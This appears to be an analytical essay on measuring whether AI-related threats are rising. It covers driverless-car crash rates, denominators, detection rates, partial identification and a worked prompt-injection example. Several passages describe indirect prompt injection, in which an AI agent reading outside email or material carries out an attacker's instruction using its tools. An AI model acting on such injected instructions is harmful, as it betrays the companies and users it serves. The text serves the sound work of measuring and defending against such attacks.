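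## Estimating a trend and testing how far it holds

Few analysts can order random inspections or run one detector over several years of data. Most have a count of reported incidents, partial information about exposure and detection, and a reader who wants to know whether the threat is getting worse. Mengesha and colleagues offer a procedure for this situation that takes one to two hours per question and lets the analyst decline to answer.

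### A question in four parts

The procedure starts with a question that names the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For attacks on AI systems, one such question might be: among companies with AI agents (subject) that read email from outside (opportunity), how many had an agent carry out an attacker's instruction (risk event) in each calendar year (timeframe)? This wording makes clear that jailbreaks, blocked attempts and accidents are excluded, while "Are AI attacks rising?" doesn't specify whether to count them.

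The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and grades the evidence. A direct measurement, such as a compulsory register of crashes, ranks highest, followed by an estimate that combines several partial sources, and then a range suggested by experts. If the highest plausible value is more than a hundred times the lowest, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains. The whole answer gets the grade of the weaker of the two estimates.

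Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and the directions of the rate and the exposure lead to one of four labels.

| | Exposure growing | Exposure shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

"Mitigating" can sound too reassuring, since total harm still rises if exposure grows faster than the rate falls.

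The analyst attaches an uncertainty factor to each estimate. A factor of 2 means that the true value very probably lies between half and twice the estimate. Software then draws many random values within those ranges and calculates how much weight each label deserves. It treats a rate that changes by less than about 5% as flat and labels it "Unclassifiable". This is a weakness, because a well-measured, steady rate gets the same label as one that nobody can measure.

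### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the method's best case, because American companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a 90% increase.

Nobody publishes the miles for each calendar year, so the researchers estimated them. An industry association put the running total at 70 million miles by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025, which implies about 57 million for 2024. For 2025, the researchers scaled up from Waymo, the largest operator, which announced its 100 millionth mile in July 2025 and its 200 millionth in February 2026. Waymo accounted for 49% of the industry's miles and 68% of its crash reports. Scaling by the average of those two shares gives about 187 million miles for 2025.

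Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4 while their number nearly doubled. The label is Mitigating, with a weight of 91%.

The mileage estimate looks unreliable, since a company's share of crash reports is a poor guide to its share of miles, but the result doesn't depend on it. The industry drove about 32 million miles from January to May 2025, and Waymo alone drove about 99 million more by December. Even if no other company had driven after May, the total would be about 131 million miles, and the rate would still have fallen, to 7.8.

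A change in the reporting rules is more worrying, because NHTSA amended them with effect from 16 June 2025 and the 2025 count therefore mixes two sets of rules. According to the agency's Federal Register notice, NHTSA added a damage threshold for less severe crashes and no longer requires several companies to report the same crash. For example, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, companies no longer have to report a crash in which another car bumps a driverless one and causes less than $1,000 of damage, with no injury or tow.

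For there to be no fall, NHTSA would have had to receive about 1,760 reports in 2025 under the old rules. If crashes were spread evenly over the year, the new rules would have had to remove about three-quarters of the reports after mid-June, which seems too many. But with the cautious mileage figure of 131 million, about 1,230 reports would be enough, only 210 more than NHTSA received.

The fall is probably real, but 91% is too high. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for an error of about 10% in the crash counts, and the rule change could easily have shifted the counts by more than that. If the old rules would have produced 40% more reports in 2025, the same formula gives Mitigating a weight of only about 40%. Comparing January to mid-June in both years would avoid the problem, because the same rules applied in both periods.

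### Questions without an answer

The method also abstained in three cases. One concerned wrongful arrests caused by facial-recognition errors, which usually become known only when they reach a court or the press. The other two concerned deliberate harm from cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

The question about cyberattacks was how many large financial firms suffer data breaches from attacks that use AI. Verizon counted 117 breaches at large firms in the first year and 50 in the second, while its count for the whole financial sector rose by 40%. Firm size is unknown for 648 of the first year's breaches and 892 of the second year's. Depending on how many of those hit large firms, the number of large-firm breaches in Verizon's data could have fallen by as much as 93% or risen as much as eightfold.

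No source records which breaches involved AI, so the researchers assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks now use it somewhere. That may be right, but it makes the question about cyberattacks in general. Exposure should be the number of attempted attacks, but the only available substitute was the number of large financial firms in the world, somewhere between 1,500 and 2,500, which has little to do with how often anyone attacks them.

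The question about scams was how many Americans lose money to investment fraud that uses deepfakes. Complaints about investment fraud grew about 1.5-fold between 2024 and 2025, but only 4,400 of the 73,000 complaints in 2025 mentioned AI. The FBI had never published a count of complaints mentioning AI before, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

The answer also depends on what counts as exposure. About 96% of American adults use the internet, a share that has barely changed since 2023, and dividing by that population makes the scams look about 1.5 times as dangerous. Dividing by the number of scam attempts would probably make them look less dangerous, since security companies report that deepfake attempts grew fourfold to fourteenfold, although for different years and settings. Mengesha and colleagues thought it more likely than not that attempts were growing faster than losses,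 but they abstained because they could not reliably estimate either.

### Choosing the denominator

The same difficulty arises with attacks on AI systems. Suppose a company detects every attack on its AI assistant, and successful attacks rise from 100 in the first year to 300 in the second.

| Divide by | First year | Second year | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1.5 million | Doubles |
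| Sessions | 20 million | 60 million | No change |
| Agents with access to tools | 10,000 | 80,000 | Falls by 63% |
| Attempted attacks | 5,000 | 30,000 | Falls by half |

All four results are correct. The average user is twice as likely to suffer an attack because people use the assistant more, as the flat rate per session shows. The rate per agent would interest an insurer that covers agents one by one. The rate per attempt measures the company's defences, which improved, but attackers tried six times as often, so three times as many attacks succeeded. For good publicity, the company would choose the rate per agent, while a competitor would choose the rate per user.

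A good denominator counts the occasions when the event could have happened. For indirect prompt injection, these are sessions in which an agent reads outside material and has tools it could misuse. Counting every chat session would dilute the rate with conversations an attacker could not reach. The denominator must also cover the same products and months as the event count. If monitoring covers only business customers, dividing its detections by all users gives a rate that falls whenever consumers join faster than businesses.

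In *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think*, Jardine (2015) argued for adjusting ordinary cybercrime figures for the size of the internet, dividing yearly figures for flaws, attacks and costs from 2008 to 2014 by measures such as users, websites and data traffic. In more than 30 comparisons, the raw numbers always looked worse than the adjusted ones. Some trends reversed after adjustment, including the trend in new software flaws, which went from getting worse to getting better. Security analyst Dan Geer summed up the argument for USENIX (2015), an association for computing professionals, writing that counts over time "will, and must, mislead".

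Part of this result is arithmetic, because the internet grew on all these measures and dividing by something that grows always makes a trend look better. Only the reversals are very informative, and some of them are doubtful. If a browser's users double and the number of flaws found in it stays the same, there are half as many flaws per user, but each user is still exposed to all of them. Jardine later conceded in *Mind the denominator* (2018) that choosing the right denominator can't fix a bad measure.

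### An index of incidents per use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 proposal for insuring AI agents, tries to adjust AI incidents for usage, as deaths per mile adjusts road deaths for distance driven. It divides an index of incidents by an index of usage, both set to 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: entries about generative AI in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's moderation figures, Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and abuse reports, and 173 lawsuits. The usage index averages Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users and daily messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, with the spending counted twice. By 2025, incidents had reached 3.8 times their 2023 level and usage had reached 19 times its 2023 level, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

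The researchers tested this result by removing one or two series at a time and recalculating the ratio. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose only when they removed both the database and the lawsuits, which left the companies' own figures. They attributed the rise to missing data for 2023.

Removing series shows whether the result depends on any one of them, but it can't reveal an error that most of them share, and the likely errors here are of that kind. If press coverage of AI incidents is declining, as the researchers suspect, the fall looks larger than it is. Companies' growing investment in detection makes it look smaller. Usage may also have grown much less than the index indicates, because newer models process far more text to answer the same question and Google runs AI on every search.

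The recorded share of incidents would have to drop to a fifth of its 2023 level to cancel the fall by itself. Smaller errors could cancel it together because they multiply. The fall would disappear if the recorded share halved and the index overstated the growth in usage by a factor of 2.5.

A reader could cite the same appendix of the paper for either a small or a large decline, depending on the comparison. In the paper's only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages rose 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by about 12%. Business spending grew 25-fold in two years while public incidents roughly doubled, so the ratio of incidents to spending fell by 91%.

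The researchers list most of these problems themselves. They add that three yearly points can't formally establish a trend, and that their incident index mixes actual harm, harm that companies prevented, and allegations in court. They also note that usage figures come mostly from consumers, while the proposal is about agents at work. They conclude that usage is rising substantially faster than incidents, and the data support that. The data don't show that attacks on AI systems are becoming rarer per session, because few of the incidents are such attacks.

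### Bounds instead of a single number

The economist Charles Manski has argued for decades against assuming a value when the inclusion probability is unknown, as analysts are usually tempted to do. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls the result "incredible certitude", meaning exact answers that rest on assumptions nobody can support. The ransomware study that gave a figure of 80.83% is a good example.

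The alternative is partial identification, which means finding every answer that fits both the data and a set of believable assumptions. The result is usually a range with a lower and an upper bound. Unlike a margin of error, this range stays wide however much data of the same kind arrives, because the uncertainty comes from cases that nobody observed. Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds but convince fewer people, a trade-off that Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

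*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied this approach early in the pandemic. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its residents, and 19.5% of those tests were positive. Without any assumption about the untested 99.5%, the share of people infected so far could have been anywhere from 0.1% to more than 99%.

Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. Few would dispute this, because clinics mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been near a patient. Manski and Molinari also assumed that positive results were correct and that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. The infected share of tested people was therefore at most 51.7%, which is the 19.5% who tested positive plus 40% of the other 80.5%. The same upper bound applies to everyone else. The lower bound was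 0.1%, based on the few infections among tested people.

A range from 0.1% to 51.7% is too wide to help a hospital planner much. But in Italy, the same reasoning showed that at most 8.6% of infected people had died, compared with 12.5% of confirmed patients. The researchers did not narrow the ranges further because they saw no credible basis for doing so, and they urged governments to test people at random.

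Critics of bounds prefer a best guess because people have to act and a wide range can seem like no answer. That objection is fair when the assumptions behind the guess are good. Otherwise, two analysts with different assumptions will publish contradictory exact numbers, and a reader can't tell which to believe. Bounds also depend on assumptions. If a company says its monitoring catches 20% to 30% of attacks and the truth is 5%, bounds based on that range will be wrong.

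### How much would have to change

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes another way to proceed, which is to begin with strong assumptions and then weaken them. For a trend, the strong assumption is that the inclusion probability did not change. The analyst weakens it until the trend disappears, and the point where that happens is the tipping point:

tipping point = growth in reports ÷ growth in exposure

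For HackerOne's prompt-injection flaws, inclusion probability would have had to grow by a factor of about 1.7 (6.4 ÷ 3.7) to explain the whole rise in the rate. For the 832 banned accounts, the equivalent factor was about 2.5 for riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. Wider bounty rules and better rewards alone could produce growth of 1.7, so HackerOne's figures are weak evidence that AI software became less secure.

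Better detection can still explain a trend with a high tipping point if the starting detection rate was low. A team that finds 1% of attacks could improve its detection rate a hundredfold, so better detection could account for the roughly twentyfold rise in OpenAI's child-abuse reports per user if the company was finding very little to begin with. A team that already finds 60% of attacks can improve at most 1.67-fold, because a detection rate can't exceed 100%. If that team's reports per session rise 1.8-fold, better detection can't be the whole explanation.

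Anyone who publishes a rising count has good reason to estimate, even roughly, what share of attacks the count included in the first year.

### A worked case

Suppose a company runs an AI agent for its customers. Its staff confirm 40 prompt injections in the first year and 180 in the second, while agent sessions grow from 1 million to 2.5 million. The company also upgrades its monitoring between the two years. Staged test attacks suggest that the old system caught 20% to 30% of attacks and the new one catches 40% to 60%.

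Reports rose 4.5-fold while sessions rose 2.5-fold, so reports per session rose 1.8-fold (4.5 ÷ 2.5). Attacks per session rose if the share of attacks caught grew less than 1.8-fold, and fell if it grew more. That share grew between about 1.3-fold (from 30% to 40%) and threefold (from 20% to 60%), so attacks per session could have risen or fallen.

| Share caught, first year | Share caught, second year | Attacks, first year | Attacks, second year | Change in attacks | Change per session |
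|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 200 | 300 | 1.5 times | 0.6 times |
| 25% | 50% | 160 | 360 | 2.25 times | 0.9 times |
| 30% | 40% | 133 | 450 | 3.4 times | 1.35 times |

The rate per session may have fallen by as much as 40% or risen by as much as 35%. Taking the middle of each range gives a fall of 10%, which sounds precise but could easily have the wrong sign. Under Mengesha and colleagues' method, this case would be Unclassifiable, between Mitigating and Escalating.

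The total number of attacks, however, clearly rose. It grew at least 1.5-fold, or at least about 1.06-fold after allowing for chance in such small counts. Staff who handle the attacks therefore have more work, whatever happened to the rate.

The range per session may also be wider than necessary. Its two ends come from assuming that the tests were wrong in opposite directions, for example that the old system was as bad as possible and the new one as good as possible. If the company used the same staged attacks for both systems, and they were all a little too easy, both estimates would be too high. Pairing 20% with 40%, or 30% with 60%, gives the same change per session, a factor of 0.9.

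#### The measurement that would settle it

Measuring one of the two shares more accurately might not show whether the rate rose or fell. Knowing the new system's share exactly would prove a fall only if that share were above 54%, and knowing the old system's share exactly would do so only if it were below about 22%. Neither could prove a rise, because the share would have to lie outside its range.

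The company could get a better measurement by running the new system over the first year's stored sessions, with the same rules for human review. If it finds 72 attacks there, the rate per session has not changed, because 72 × 2.5 = 180. Fewer than 72 would mean the rate rose, and more would mean it fell. The company doesn't need to know what share of attacks the new system catches, as long as that share is the same in both years.

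Suppose it finds 100. The change per session is then 180 ÷ 100 ÷ 2.5 = 0.72, a fall of 28%, and allowing for chance, the true figure could be between about 0.56 and 0.92. A count of 72 would mean no change. If it found between about 54 and 92, the difference from 72 could be due to chance, and the company would have to report no detectable change in the rate.

If the company has deleted the first year's sessions, it can run the old system on the second year's instead. The dividing line is then 100 attacks (40 × 2.5). This test is weaker because attackers may have learned to avoid the old system by then, and the resulting low count would look like a fall in attacks. Running the new system on the first year's sessions avoids this problem, since attackers could not have adapted to software that did not yet exist. Storing customers' sessions for a year raises privacy problems, but the company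 could keep only a random sample, as long as it is large enough to contain several dozen attacks.

### A procedure for making or checking a claim

The order matters, because a mistake in an early step can make the later ones pointless.

1. Define the event. Write down the subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe, and decide whether blocked attempts and researchers' demonstrations count.
2. Fix the unit. Choose between prompts, sessions, accounts, campaigns and victims, and merge duplicates before counting anything.
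3. Describe the source. Find out who decides what goes in, what they can't see, and what they gain by publishing.
4. Look for series breaks. List the dates of new software, thresholds, laws, forms and contributors, and compare only periods under the same rules. Give late reports the same time to arrive for each period.
5. Choose the exposure. Use the number of occasions on which the event could have happened, for the same products and months as the count. If another reasonable denominator reverses the trend, report both.
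6. Estimate detection in each period. Staged attacks, a review of unflagged cases, or old and new systems on the same data can all help. If nothing is available, calculate the tipping point and ask whether a change of that size is believable.
7. Find an independent series. A decoy, a repeated scan, a random survey or a record of financial losses is worth more than another database that reads the same newspapers.
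8. Calculate the bounds. Combine the extremes of exposure and detection, add the effect of chance if the counts are small, and see whether the range includes no change.
9. Word the claim to match. In the worked case, "reported prompt injections rose 4.5-fold" is accurate, and so is "attacks rose at least 1.5-fold if our detection estimates are right". "Our agent is under attack more often" could refer to the total or to the rate per session, and the company has evidence only for the total.
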